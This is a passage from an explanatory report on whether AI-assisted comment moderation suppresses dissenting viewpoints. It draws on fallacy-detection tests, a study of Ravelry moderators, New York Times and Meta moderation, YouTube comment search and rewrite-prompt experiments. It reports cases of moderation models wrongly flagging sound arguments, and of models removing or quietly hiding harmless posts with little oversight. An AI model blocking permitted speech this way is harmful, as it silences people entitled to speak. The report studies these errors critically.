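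Even the winning system would wrongly flag many comments on a site where fallacies were uncommon. If 100 of 1,000 comments contained a fallacy, it would correctly flag about 78 of them and wrongly flag about 152 of the other 900, so roughly two thirds of its warnings would go to people who had committed no fallacy. The real proportion might be lower, since most sound comments resemble a fallacy less closely than those in the test.

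Singh, Pathak and Singh measured how much that resemblance matters. They used news comments, some containing fallacies and others labelled as having none. For each fallacious comment, they had a language model write a sound argument on the same topic using the same scheme. They then compared how often four systems flagged these sound arguments with how often they flagged the comments labelled as having no fallacies.

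| System | Ordinary comments wrongly flagged | Sound arguments resembling a fallacy wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | 16.6% | 58.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.1% | 37.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.9% | 66.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.5% | 33.0% |

Three people checked whether 72 of the new arguments were sound and accepted 67. The classifier still flagged 30 of the 53 accepted arguments that were based on the news comments. To test whether it was reacting to machine-written prose, the team had the model that wrote the first arguments write a second set on the same topics with different schemes. The classifier labelled 85.9% of these with the fallacy that matched their new scheme and only 0.4% with the original fallacy. It had learned to recognise patterns of argument but was poor at judging whether people used them well.

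The researchers also found 13 sound arguments of this kind written by people, and the classifier flagged seven of them. It flagged only 21 of 110 genuine arguments that did not share a pattern with a listed fallacy. Thirteen arguments are too few for a reliable rate, and the researchers say the rates for their generated arguments don't predict what a deployed system would do. But there is convincing evidence that resemblance itself causes the trained classifier to make errors.

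The language models' results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. The rates in the table come from a prompt that asked for the type of fallacy. When the prompt asked only whether a comment was fallacious, all three models flagged the ordinary comments more often than the sound arguments that resembled fallacies. A site owner could therefore change which comments fail the check by rewording the prompt.

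Whether these errors hurt one side more depends on how often each side's comments resemble a fallacy. The earlier page has 1,000 dissenting and 9,000 mainstream comments. If all of them are sound, but 40% of the dissenting comments and 20% of the mainstream ones resemble a fallacy, Claude Sonnet 5 would flag 29.5% of the dissenting comments and 26.8% of the mainstream ones, based on its rates in the table. The trained classifier would flag 33.5% and 25.1%. Despite its many errors, Claude would flag the two sides at almost the same rate. The gap would be larger if the software also rated unpopular premises as less plausible, which this calculation leaves out.

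No published study appears to have measured whether fallacy checks on live websites flag contrarian comments more often than others. *Beyond Logical Forms* (2026), which proposes a way for language models to classify fallacies, warns that the method could amplify the models' biases and lead to unfair detection, but it does not test whether this happens. Some models show political leanings when they judge hate speech, and these could also affect how they judge arguments. The evidence shows that fallacy checks wrongly flag many sound arguments, but their effect on unpopular views is still an inference.

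### Polite but pessimistic comments

A check for negativity can flag a viewpoint more directly. It might accurately flag "Closing the street would hurt the shops" but not "Closing the street would help the shops". It would then fail a matched-pair test without making a mistake, because the negative part of the comment is also its viewpoint.

The effect could be much larger than from removing heated comments. Suppose that 60% of the dissenting comments on the same page predict harm, compared with 10% of the mainstream ones, and that the software removes all of those comments. That leaves 400 dissenting comments and 8,100 mainstream ones, so the dissenting share falls from 10% to 4.7%, even if nobody has been rude. These percentages are invented, but opponents of a plan usually have to say that something is wrong with it.

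The side that a negativity check penalises would depend on the proposal. If the street were already closed and the council proposed reopening it to cars, today's opponents could write hopeful comments about trade, while today's supporters would warn about pollution and accidents. The check would tend to favour supporters of a change over its critics, regardless of their politics. It could also penalise the majority if most people opposed the plan.

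How far real systems behave this way depends on what they treat as negative. A toxicity score is meant to reflect rudeness, so it should not penalise a calm prediction of failure, but an instruction to reject "negative" comments could easily lead a language model to do so. The fallacy studies offer some indirect evidence that emotion makes these judgements harder. Helwe and colleagues found that both people and models had trouble with appeals to emotion, perhaps because a text can be emotional without being fallacious. *ArgBench* (2026), a broader test of language models on argument tasks, also gives examples of models misnaming such appeals. Those examples were all fallacies, so they don't show that the models would reject a sound but gloomy forecast. Testing that would require pairs of equally polite comments, one predicting that the shops will lose trade and the other that they will gain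 it.

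## What happened on sites where AI removes or holds comments?

The experiments on toxicity and fallacies tested software on texts that researchers had collected or written. On a live site, people can overrule the software, and commenters react to it. Testing for suppression requires both the rejected and the published comments. The fullest records of both come from a debate group whose moderators were all human. Much less is public about The New York Times, Meta and YouTube, where AI does part of the moderation.

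### Human moderators on a knitting site

Ravelry is a social network for people who knit, crochet and weave. One of its busiest groups, Big Issues Debate, is for debating politics, religion and gender. Conservatives are a minority there, and some have accused the moderators of bias. A liberal member wrote of these complaints, "I don't think that's true, but then I wouldn't, would I?" *Perceptions of Censorship and Moderation Bias in Political Debate Forums*, a 2018 paper by Shen, Yoder and colleagues, tested the accusation on 350,376 posts by 3,320 people from 2007 to 2017.

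The group suits this kind of study because its moderators rarely delete anything. Members flag posts that they think break the rules, one of which is "Behave civilly". A moderator who agrees crosses out the offending words but leaves them readable, so the researchers could see what the moderators objected to as well as what they let through.

Shen and colleagues measured viewpoint using the "agree" and "disagree" tags that readers can add to any post. They counted a user as holding the minority view in a thread if the user's posts there received more "disagree" than "agree" tags, and as a minority user overall if this happened in most of the user's threads. As a check, two people labelled 40 posts as liberal or conservative, and their labels matched the tags almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.916).

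The team also had to account for behaviour, since minority users might break the rules more often. Software sorted sentences into ten kinds by what they do in a conversation, such as making a claim or correcting someone. Three kinds were noticeably more common in posts that moderators had crossed out: personal opinions, exclamations (including a sarcastic "le sigh") and sentences that question or judge other people's views. The team gave each post a risk score based on whichever of the three was most pronounced in it.

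Shen and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression, which in simplified form is

ln[p / (1 − p)] = b₀ + b₁ × minority + b₂ × risk + b₃ × record.

Here p is the probability that moderators act on a post, and "minority" is 1 for minority users and 0 for everyone else. "Record" is the number of times moderators had acted on the user's posts in the previous 30 days. The full model also has terms for combinations of these factors. The odds ratio, e^b₁, is the factor by which being in the minority multiplies the odds of moderation when risk and record are the same.

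That odds ratio was 5.7. A rise of one standard deviation in the risk score multiplied the odds by 1.65, and the same rise in a user's record multiplied them by 1.33. Yet Shen and colleagues call the bias small and its impact negligible, because Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, was only 0.13.

Both figures can be right if moderators rarely act. Suppose they cross out words in 2 of every 1,000 majority posts. With an odds ratio of 5.7, they would do the same in about 11 of every 1,000 minority posts. If both groups write equally often, Cohen's d for those rates is about 0.11, close to the published figure. Moderators would leave about 989 of every 1,000 minority posts alone, so the debate would lose very little, but they would still act on minority posts more than five times as often as on majority posts.

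The gap may come from how posts were flagged rather than from the moderators' decisions. Moderators judged posts that members had flagged, and liberals had far more allies to flag conservatives than the other way round, so even fair decisions would produce the same pattern. The complaints fit this explanation. Most of the users whose posts moderators had crossed out accepted that they had broken a rule, but objected that similar posts by other people had not been crossed out. The risk score is also crude, because it treats an exclamation as risky whether it is friendly or contemptuous, so minority users may have been ruder in ways that it missed.

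Even so, this is a better test of bias against a viewpoint than any available for the AI systems below. It also shows that human moderation is not a neutral standard for judging software.

### How The New York Times sorts comments

The New York Times has long moderated comments before publishing them, and its moderators once read every one. In September 2016 it announced plans to work with Jigsaw on a model trained on the moderators' past decisions, and it launched the new process in June 2017. *Shifting Gatekeeping Practices and Audience Engagement Under AI-Assisted Comment Moderation* (Rajadesingan, 2026) compares the newspaper's comment pages before and after the change.

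The model estimates the probability that the moderators would reject each new comment and gives a reason, for example that the comment is inflammatory or insubstantial. Moderators see the comments as dots on a histogram, arranged from least to most likely to be rejected. They read a sample from different parts of the chart and decide whether to publish.

Sampling saves a lot of reading, but it could lead moderators to reject a comment because of the others grouped with it. If they read 10 of the 200 comments in one band of the chart, found nine abusive and rejected the whole band, they would reject any calm objection among the other 190 without reading it. Rajadesingan does not explain what moderators do with the comments they don't sample, so this is only a possible weakness.

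The model could also learn the moderators' preferences, just as a toxicity classifier can learn its raters'. Research that Rajadesingan reviews found that readers recommended comments with profanity or partisan language more often, while the newspaper's staff were less likely to feature them. This doesn't show that staff rejected partisan comments, because a comment can be published without being featured.

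In other studies that Rajadesingan reviews, moderators welcomed AI's help with clear abuse but doubted that it could judge borderline comments that need context. Sharply worded dissent is probably often one of these borderline cases.

### More articles open to comment

Rajadesingan left out the trial period from September 2016 to July 2017 and paired 12 randomly chosen months from the three years before it with the same months four years later, so that both sets fell at similar points in the US election cycle. The sample had about 3.6 million comments and 79,824 articles, 19,090 of which allowed comments.

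The clearest change was that readers could comment on a larger share of articles. The estimated share open to comment rose from 11.9% to 26.9% for articles on contentious social issues, such as abortion and gun rights, and from 8.8% to 24.8% for other articles. These estimates come from a regression that adjusted for an article's length, its page in the print edition and whether it appeared on a weekend.

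Rajadesingan describes the increase in articles open for comment as less pronounced for social issues, and finds this worrying because political discussion can expose people to other views. The odds that an article was open rose less for social issues (2.7-fold) than for other articles (3.4-fold), but the increases in percentage points were almost identical, at 15 and 16. Articles on social issues were still slightly more likely than others to be open for comment. The biggest gains were in lighter sections that had seldom allowed comments, such as Crosswords & Games, Real Estate and Theater. Gains in the U.S. and World sections were about average.

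No one can comment on a closed article, whatever their view, so opening more articles to comments could help dissenters even if moderators became stricter with them. Suppose a newspaper opens ten articles, each attracts 20 dissenting comments, and it publishes 90% of them, or 180. If it instead opened 22 such articles and published 70% of the dissenting comments, it would publish 308.

### Did the comments themselves change?

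To compare quality, Rajadesingan took 5,000 comments on social issues from each of the 24 months. Jigsaw's public classifiers scored them on eight qualities and on how likely the newspaper's moderators were to reject them. The table shows the share of comments that scored above 0.5.

| Measure | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Likely rejection | 27.3% | 26.9% |
| Attack on the article's author | 7.0% | 7.1% |
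| Attack on another commenter | 19.8% | 20.0% |
| Incoherent | 18.7% | 19.9% |
| Inflammatory | 30.5% | 29.4% |
| Obscene | 3.0% | 2.9% |
| Spam | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Insubstantial | 26.0% | 27.1% |
| Toxic | 1.9% | 2.9% |

No figure changed by more than 1.2 percentage points, and Rajadesingan concludes that overall quality hardly changed. Toxic comments became about 50% more common but remained rare. Individual sections varied more, with comments in Business Day getting worse on nearly every measure and those in World improving. Stricter moderation may explain the improvement in World, but the newspaper could have tightened its policy there for reasons unrelated to AI.

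The classifiers are fairly imprecise for measuring such small changes. Two people checked them on 100 comments from each period. For inflammatory comments, the software was right 71% of the time before the change and 73% after it. A check this small could easily miss a shift of several points in accuracy, which would be larger than any change in the table.

The first row covers comments published before the change, when human moderators read and approved every one. The classifier scored 27% of those on social issues above 0.5 for likely rejection, so a site that automatically blocked everything above that threshold would have lost them. The newspaper may use a different model from the public one, and a site could choose a higher threshold, but the figure suggests that human review keeps many comments that software would reject.

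### Who commented more, and what the study could not see

Among people who commented in a given month, the average number of articles they commented on rose by about 17%. The increase came mainly from prolific commenters, whose average rose from 9.3 articles a month to 11.5. Rajadesingan defined them as people whose commenting over the previous six months was more than two standard deviations above the mean. How often less active people commented did not change significantly.

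The mix of commenters also changed. People who had commented on no more than two articles in the previous six months fell from 59% of commenters to 52%, while the moderately active group grew from 34% to 41%. The prolific group stayed at about 7%. Occasional commenters may have become more active, or many may have left. Either change could alter the balance of opinion on a page. The prolific group's extra activity could also alter it, since research that Rajadesingan cites found that very vocal users of social media are disproportionately partisan.

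The study can't show whether any viewpoint gained or lost, because Rajadesingan did not label comments by viewpoint. Labeling the published comments would not have been enough, because the rejected ones were unavailable. Suppose readers submit 1,000 comments before the change, 100 of them dissenting, and the moderators reject 10% from each side. The page then shows 90 dissenting comments and 810 others. After the change, readers submit another 1,000 comments, 150 of them dissenting. If the new system rejects 60 of those (40%) and 40 of the other 850 (4.7%), the page again shows 90 and 810. The balance of published comments and the overall rejection rate of 10% would be the same as before, even though a dissenting comment would now be more than eight times as likely to be rejected as any other comment.

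The study also cannot show that AI caused the changes it found. Between the two periods, the newspaper gained many subscribers and the presidency passed from Barack Obama to Donald Trump, and there was no comparable newspaper without AI to serve as a control. Rajadesingan acknowledges these limits and treats the results as correlations. The comments also date from years before today's language models, so the study is better evidence about a trained classifier used with human moderators than about a language model working alone.

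### Meta's move to language models

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is giving AI a larger share of the decisions. In March, Meta (2026) announced that it would introduce more advanced AI systems over the next few years, each only after it consistently outperformed existing methods. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (Wallace, 2026), an article in Fortune, cites the Financial Times as reporting that language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests by June, and that Meta aimed to automate at least 90% in some categories by the end of 2026.

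The test results Meta published with its announcement mostly concern scams, impersonation and sexual solicitation. The new systems caught twice as much sexual solicitation as the review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. These results are weak evidence of how the systems handle political comments, because a fake login page is much easier to define than an unreasonable tone. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta promises to evaluate fairness as well as accuracy, but it doesn't give error rates for different political groups.

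Some Meta employees think the company is moving to AI moderation too fast. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports an insider's complaint that the models still remove harmless content or hide it without telling its author, and that there is too little oversight. According to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, internal critics also say that Meta has too few measures of the models' performance. Meta rejects the criticism and says that in its tests, language models made 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and found 10% more violations.

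Meta and its critics could both be right, because Meta's published average doesn't show how errors are split between political sides. Suppose human reviewers wrongly remove 100 political posts, 50 from each side, and the models wrongly remove 87, 60 from one side and 27 from the other. The models would make 13% fewer errors overall but wrongly remove 10 more posts from one side than the human reviewers did.

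According to heise online, Meta trained the models partly on human reviewers' past decisions, including decisions on appeals. Appeal decisions are useful for training because they correct mistakes, but they cover only the mistakes that someone appealed. If one side had given up on appealing, the training data would have included fewer corrections of mistakes made against it.

### Political mistakes in the autumn of 2026

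Several political groups complained about Meta in October 2026, and the company mostly blamed its automated systems. The most serious dispute was in Brazil, where President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva was running for re-election against Flávio Bolsonaro. Lula's campaign told the electoral court that Meta had restricted sharing of some of his posts and favoured his opponent. The newspaper Folha de S. Paulo reported that Meta staff had acknowledged in internal messages that Lula's accounts were restricted compared with Bolsonaro's.

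The campaign also complained about automatic translation. One comment called Flávio a future prisoner ("futuro presidiário"), but Meta's software translated it as "future president", so anyone relying on the translation would have read an attack as support. Brazilian voters could read the original, so the error probably had little effect on the election. A matched-pair test, with Lula's name in the same sentence, would help show whether the error was political. If the software again produced "president", the likely cause would be the resemblance between "presidiário" and "presidente".

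On October 15 the court ordered Meta to treat the candidates equally or pay about $98,000 a day. Meta denied any unequal treatment and blamed technical errors. It listed 17 measures, including a promise to have people review any automatic restriction on the campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours. The electoral prosecutor's office replied that the errors had varied by candidate, which weakened Meta's explanation, and that Meta had not fully explained how its AI tool treated content about each candidate. Bolsonaro's campaign then said that Meta had treated it unfairly too. Lula won the runoff, and by early November the court had not decided whether to fine Meta.

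This case at least involves a comparison between two sides. But the public complaints are mostly individual examples, and nobody has published how many posts each campaign submitted and how many Meta restricted. The evidence justifies the court's questions but doesn't establish a bias against Lula's supporters.

In the United States, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a coalition of protest groups, for about 90 minutes on October 17, during a national day of action. Its administrators could not get back in for several hours. A Meta spokesman first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. The next day he said security systems had detected a tool based on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, reading profiles and posts. Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Says Claude AI Tool Triggered No Kings Instagram Suspension* (2026) likewise reports that this "reading" activity triggered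 the security system.

If either explanation is right, the software was reacting to how the accounts behaved, so the case is not evidence about tone checks. Still, a protest movement is likely to post and share much more than usual on the day of a major protest, when a suspension does the most damage. Nobody compared No Kings with equally busy accounts from other political groups, so it isn't clear whether the rule affected one side more. Wallace reports that Meta also said automation had wrongly taken down the page of a Senate candidate in Florida.

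Candidates and large movements can get a company's attention within hours. Meta says people will still make the final decision when someone appeals a disabled account, but it does not promise this for a single removed comment. A person who loses one comment about a local traffic scheme is unlikely to get a court order or a spokesman's explanation, so such mistakes would rarely become public.

### Searching for an opinion on YouTube

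YouTube's comment search tool of June 2026 makes it much easier for channel owners to find and delete comments that express a particular opinion, though it doesn't judge comments by itself. Owners could previously search only for exact words. Now they can describe a subject in up to 100 characters and the software finds comments with that meaning, according to PPC Land's *YouTube's new AI comment search understands what creators mean* (2026). They can also choose a suggested topic, such as "Negative feedback", or pick one comment and ask for similar ones.

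YouTube presents the tool partly as protection for the people who make videos. *YouTube adds AI-powered comment filtering* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes the company's example of a channel owner who searches for "comments about my appearance" to review them together. This is a good use, since cruel remarks can be worded in so many ways that a list of forbidden words will miss many of them.

The same search can find comments that make a particular argument. If the town council posted a video promoting the high-street plan, its staff could search for "closing the street will hurt shops". The results might include comments about lost trade, empty windows and customers going to the retail park, even if none used the search's wording. Since August 2025, owners have been able to select many comments and act on them together, so staff could remove most of the opposition in a few minutes. If the channel's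 rules welcomed all opinions, this would be suppression by the council, which would have used the AI to find the comments it chose to remove.

The tool removes nothing automatically, and owners could always delete critical comments one at a time, but it makes those comments easier to find. Reading 5,000 comments by hand to find 300 objections would take hours, which probably protected some dissenters on busy channels. A fair-minded owner could also use the search to find objections and answer them. PPC Land and Hutchinson describe the features but do not measure how owners use them, so there is no evidence yet of how often owners delete comments because of their viewpoint.

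Deleting comments can also change YouTube's summary of a discussion. On videos with many comments, Google's AI groups them into topics that viewers can browse. According to Google's *Review & reply to comments*, a topic disappears if the video's owner removes the comments under it. If the council deleted the objections about the shops, visitors to its video would not see them or a topic showing that anyone had raised them.

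## Does a view survive when its author is asked to restate it more mildly?

Prompting an author to reword an objection more mildly is much better for the author than deleting it, if the milder version still makes the objection. Experiments with such prompts have measured how many people revise their comments and how polite the revisions are, but have seldom checked whether the revisions keep the original meaning.

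### Can people put every legitimate claim politely?

One side in a long-running dispute holds that a view survives milder wording. Someone who writes "Only a fool would close the high street" can remove the insult and keep the objection. The philosopher John Rawls treated civility as a duty, which, according to Oh and Downey (2024) in *Does Algorithmic Content Moderation Promote Democratic Discourse?*, includes listening to others, being fair-minded and making reasonable accommodations to their views. If this side is right, an honest author can answer a rewrite prompt in a minute, and may gain readers who would have stopped at the insult.

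The US Supreme Court was more doubtful in *Cohen v. California* (1971). Paul Cohen wore a jacket with the words "F*** the Draft" in a Los Angeles courthouse, and California convicted him of disturbing the peace. The Court overturned the conviction 5–4. Justice John Marshall Harlan reasoned that people often choose words as much for their emotional force as for their literal meaning, and that a government that forbids particular words risks suppressing ideas too. A jacket that said "I oppose the draft" would have shown which side Cohen was on, but not how strongly he felt. The ruling limits only governments, but Harlan's point about language also applies to newspapers.

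The political philosopher Iris Marion Young made a related criticism of the standards by which theorists judge public debate. In *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000), she argued that a preference for calm, orderly argument can leave people formally included in a discussion but not taken seriously. Oh and Downey draw on Young and others to argue that incivility can help marginalised people be heard.

Carstens and Friess (2024), in *AI Within Online Discussions*, apply a similar criticism to software. They find that AI tools for improving discussions concentrate on civility and rational argument, and warn that this favours people with more education. Some programs that search for arguments discard stories and questions as non-arguments. A disabled resident's account of failing to reach the chemist gives the council a reason to reconsider the high-street plan, but such a program might not count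 it as an argument.

Oh and Downey ran Perspective on over 1.8 million tweets about abortion in Ireland in 2018 and over 6 million in the United States in 2020. In both countries it gave higher scores to tweets by women and by supporters of abortion rights. A threshold on those scores would therefore have burdened one side more. But the scores don't show that these users needed harsh words to make their point. Support for abortion rights was also not an unpopular view in Ireland, where about two thirds of voters took that side in the 2018 referendum.

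One proposed remedy is to moderate intolerance and hate speech, even when politely worded, instead of incivility. This would spare angry campaigners, but it would also require software to judge people's attitudes towards others, which is much closer to judging viewpoints than checking tone is.

### An accusation of bad faith and its polite paraphrase

Suppose a commenter writes, "The consultation was a sham. The council had already decided to close the street, and its leader lied to us about it." After a warning about hostile tone, the commenter instead posts, "I feel the consultation could have been more open, and I hope the council will listen more carefully next time."

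The first version contains two factual claims that the second omits: that the decision came before the consultation, and that the leader knowingly denied this. Both versions criticise the council, so someone labelling comments as for or against it would record no change. But in the second, the commenter no longer states a position on whether the leader was honest, and a journalist reading the page would have no reason to check the dates.

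In a 2019 comment quoted in the LessWrong post *Some Basic Level of Mutual Respect*, Benjamin Hoffman says people often suggest a softer "equivalent" wording to him that "in fact omits important substantive criticisms I mean to make". He wants to be able to say that an opinion is false and also that the process behind it is untrustworthy. The post argues that the second criticism will sound harsh in any wording, because the hypothesis itself is disrespectful. It also cites Wei Dai's explanation that people take offence to defend their status, so serious criticism will offend wherever deserving it lowers someone's status.

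A defender of politeness could fairly reply that the commenter chose a bad paraphrase. A better one might be, "The council signed the paving contract on March 3 and opened the consultation on April 10. I believe its leader knew the matter was settled when he told us it wasn't." This is a better comment than the original because it keeps both claims, contains no insult and adds evidence.

But the milder version still accuses someone of lying. If the software flags hostility towards a person, it may flag this version too, and the commenter could then soften only the accusation itself. Many commenters also won't have the date of the contract. A commenter can therefore keep an accusation of bad faith by wording it politely if the site flags only insults, but not if it flags any comment that reflects badly on someone's motives.

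The LessWrong post drew a strong reply from the person whose remark it criticised. He argued that nobody "just" states that someone is acting in bad faith, because the words and tone also suggest what should happen to the accused, such as an apology, punishment or expulsion from the group. This supports the idea that tone carries content, but it also gives a reason for restraint, because an author may not want to defend everything the tone implies.

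The milder version can be more accurate. If the commenter only suspects that the leader knew, "lied" overstates the case, and a prompt that led to "I suspect he knew" would improve the comment. The same edit would weaken a true claim if the commenter had seen an email that proves it. The comments could look identical in both cases, so a researcher would have to ask the author what they knew to tell whether the edit had improved the comment or weakened it.

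### What people do when software objects to a draft

The largest public experiment with a rewrite prompt predates moderation by today's language models. In *Reconsidering Tweets*, Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2021), who all worked for Twitter at the time, tested the prompt on 219,052 Twitter users over six weeks in early 2021. Twitter used a classifier to detect offensive replies in English and randomly assigned the users who wrote them to see a prompt or to post as usual. Those who saw the prompt could send the reply unchanged, edit it or delete it. Twitter prompted nobody more than twice a day.

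Before the trial, five people rated each of 1,929 replies for which the classifier would have triggered the prompt, and a majority of the raters judged 95% of them toxic. The results therefore mostly concern plainly abusive replies, which may be easier to soften than a harsh but arguable opinion.

Users sent 69% of the prompted replies unchanged, edited 22% and cancelled 9%. The three researchers compared the drafts with the posted versions of 100 edited replies and judged 37% of the edits less offensive, 60% equally offensive and 3% more offensive. If those shares held for all the edits, roughly 81 of every 1,000 prompted replies would be edited to be less offensive, 132 would be edited but remain equally offensive, and 7 would become more offensive.

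| Outcome | Replies out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Sent unchanged | 690 |
| Cancelled | 90 |
| Edited, less offensive | 81 |
| Edited, equally offensive | 132 |
| Edited, more offensive | 7 |

Many edits in the fourth row were cosmetic. Some users replaced letters in a swear word with asterisks, and others changed nothing of substance.

The prompt doesn't seem to have silenced people in general. Users who could receive it sent 6.4% fewer offensive replies than the control group. They also sent about 1.3% more replies in total, though chance could explain that increase. The margin of error rules out an average fall in total replies of much more than 1%. The researchers did not compare viewpoints, so people with one viewpoint could still have replied less.

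An optional prompt like this one removes far fewer comments than automatic blocking. The earlier page of 10,000 comments had 150 heated dissenting comments and 450 heated mainstream ones. If the commenters reacted like Twitter's users, they would cancel about 14 of the dissenting comments and 41 of the mainstream ones. Dissenting comments would still make up 9.9% of the page, compared with 9.04% if the software blocked every heated comment.

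If replies had to pass the software's check before being published, as they would under the feature Respectify's maker has described, the 69% of users who sent their replies unchanged on Twitter would have to revise or give up. If they split in the same proportion as the other users, 29% of all prompted authors would give up, including about 44 of the 150 dissenters. The true figure could easily be higher, since people who refused to revise are probably less willing to do so than those who agreed.

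The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, has developed Tone Check, a feature that warns less experienced editors when a model detects promotional or otherwise non-neutral language in their additions. The Foundation began a randomised trial of the feature on the French, Japanese and Portuguese Wikipedias in September 2025, according to its *Run an A/B test to evaluate impact of Tone Check* (2025).

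The Wikimedia Foundation's *Report on Tone Check leading indicators* (2025) gives interim results for September 8 to 22, when Tone Check appeared in 421 editing sessions. Editors completed 66.7% of the edits in which it appeared, compared with 68.3% of similar edits in the control group. The difference is small enough to be due to chance.

In 57% of published edits that had triggered Wikipedia's feature, the editor dismissed at least one warning. The same editor may have acted on another warning in that edit, so Wikipedia's figures don't separate unchanged edits from revised ones as clearly as Twitter's do. Dismissals were more common on desktop computers (63.8%) than on phones (39%). Perhaps people writing on phones found it easier to accept a suggestion than to explain why they disagreed, but the interim data don't show whether this is the reason.

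The foundation planned to pause any expansion if the completion rate fell by 20% or more, which would be a drop from the control group's 68.3% to about 55%. This is a generous limit for a tool meant to help newcomers contribute. According to later Wikimedia Foundation records, Tone Check became a default feature on the three test wikis, while extending it to all wikis was still an open task.

### What happened to the meaning of the revised drafts?

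Katsaros and colleagues coded each edit for what had changed in the offensive wording and whether the result was less offensive, but they did not check whether the tweet still expressed the same position. Outside raters separately judged 34% of 1,113 edited tweets not toxic, but they saw only the posted version, so they could not have noticed if an edit had removed an argument.

Examples in the Twitter codebook show that this kind of coding can miss changes in meaning. In one, given as a successful softening, the author removes a crude phrase about someone being humiliated by Trump. The new version still calls the person a moron but no longer mentions Trump. In another example, an insult to Jesus becomes a claim that he never existed, and the code records only that the two versions are equally offensive. The researchers invented these examples, so the examples can't show how often real edits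 changed the meaning. But a coder who followed the codebook would have had no place to record such a change.

In a smaller experiment, researchers asked participants what they thought of their own revisions. Chang, Schluger and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2022), in *Thread With Caution*, tested a browser tool called ConvoWizard on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The tool used a model to estimate the probability that the next comment in a thread would be uncivil. While a participant typed a reply, it updated the estimate every five seconds to include the draft, and showed a red background if the risk had risen.

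The model had learned from threads in which moderators removed uncivil comments, and it forecast how a conversation would go rather than checking a draft's tone. Even a polite draft expressing an unpopular opinion could therefore raise the predicted risk if similar opinions tended to provoke other people. Chang and colleagues did not test whether that happened, but they warn that such tools could discourage disagreement or police its tone, especially on contentious topics.

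In the first phase, 47 people used the tool for a month and completed a survey. Of the 35 who remembered seeing the feedback on their drafts change, 25 said it had affected what they wrote and 21 said it had affected whether they posted. These are counts of people affected at least once. Chang and colleagues don't report what share of drafts participants posted unchanged, revised or abandoned.

Fourteen people continued into a two-month second phase, in which the tool randomly switched its warnings on or off for each discussion. The researchers matched 334 pairs of replies by author and level of risk. In tense threads, people spent about 9% longer on a reply when they saw warnings. They also asked more questions (20.4% of sentences versus 15.3%) and wrote in a formal style more often (87.1% of replies versus 81.8%). The length of their replies did not change significantly.

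Chang and colleagues reason that participants could not have changed their meaning drastically, because they were there to debate. One participant agreed that certain words "could be altered without changing the meat of my messages". Another kept rewording replies until the warning colour disappeared and later judged them "too wishy-washy to change anyone's view". In answer to a later question, a participant, perhaps the same one, complained that the rewording made it harder to earn a delta, the mark that users award to someone who persuades them to change their mind.

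A vaguer reply may take the same side as the original but persuade fewer people, and a dissenter usually wants to persuade people as well as be counted. Readers could check next summer whether the shops were "dead in a year", but the claim that they "may face some challenges" would be true even if only one shop lost a single customer.

Among participants who said that the warnings had affected their language, 44% reported using more facts and data rather than personal experience and feelings. This shift probably improves many arguments, but it worried Young, and Carstens and Friess warn about it, because it favours people who have data. The replies also scored as more analytic, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

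Participants may sometimes have softened replies that didn't need it. In the survey, 29 of the 47 said the tool at least sometimes warned about replies that clearly would not increase tension. One complained that it marked every discussion of a particular slur as tense because the word appeared in it, and another that it treated quoted words as the author's own. A commenter who quotes an insult to criticise it might delete the quotation to remove the warning, leaving the criticism without its evidence.

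The participants were volunteers with an interest in civility, and only 14 of them took part in the controlled phase. The study is good evidence that warnings can change how people write, but the complaints about weaker arguments come from one or two people and show only that this can happen.

The Wikipedia trial is weak evidence about opinions for a different reason. Editors of an encyclopedia are supposed to leave their own opinions out. If someone changes "the town's best-loved restaurant" to "a restaurant in the town", the feature has worked because the edit removes a judgement, but the same edit to a comment about the high street would remove the comment's point. Even a perfect result in the trial would therefore be little evidence about comment pages. The trial's measures included completed edits, biased language and reverts, in which another editor undoes a change. Edits that people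 had revised after a warning were about half as likely to be reverted as comparable edits in the control group, though part of that gap may exist because people who accept advice are better editors anyway.

### A prompt about one side's slogan

Some prompts respond to phrases associated with one side of a dispute. Katsaros and colleagues list Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods, among the platforms that had adopted rewrite prompts. In 2021 it announced a further notice that invited users to edit a post before publishing if it contained phrases such as "All Lives Matter", which critics of the Black Lives Matter movement often use.

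Many people find "All Lives Matter" dismissive because they read it as a refusal to acknowledge racism against Black people in particular. The slogan contains no insult or swear word that an author could remove, and the offence comes from the position it expresses in the debate over racism. An author could restate that position at greater length, for example by writing that campaigns against police violence should cover victims of every race. Some readers would find this less hostile, but others would object just as much.

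A notice that appears for "All Lives Matter" but not for "Black Lives Matter" would fail a matched-pair test by design. That alone does not make it suppression, because the author could still publish the slogan, and a site may decide that the slogan breaks a rule against racism. If the rules allow the opinion, judging suppression requires comparing how many authors on each side changed or abandoned their posts. Twitter's trial doesn't provide this comparison, because most of its prompts concerned abuse. People who see a slogan as a statement of principle might be less willing to edit it than to remove an insult, or they might fear that the notice was the first step towards a ban.

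### When a language model suggests the new wording

A prompt to revise can also include suggested wording, which makes revision easier but gives the software more influence over what the author says. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (2023), Argyle and colleagues used GPT-3, a language model now several generations old, to suggest rewordings during online conversations about gun regulation. The suggestions improved the tone and perceived quality of the conversations without systematically changing their content or people's policy attitudes. This bears on whether substance survived, but unchanged attitudes do not show that each rewording was faithful, because someone can keep an opinion while sending a message that no longer expresses it.

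In a newer experiment, reported in *Detecting and Enhancing Intellectual Humility in Online Political Discourse*, D'Alonzo, Chen and colleagues (2026) wanted people to show intellectual humility, which means recognizing the limits of their own knowledge. They distinguish this from politeness. They say a humble comment can be angry or negative if it leaves room for the conversation to continue.

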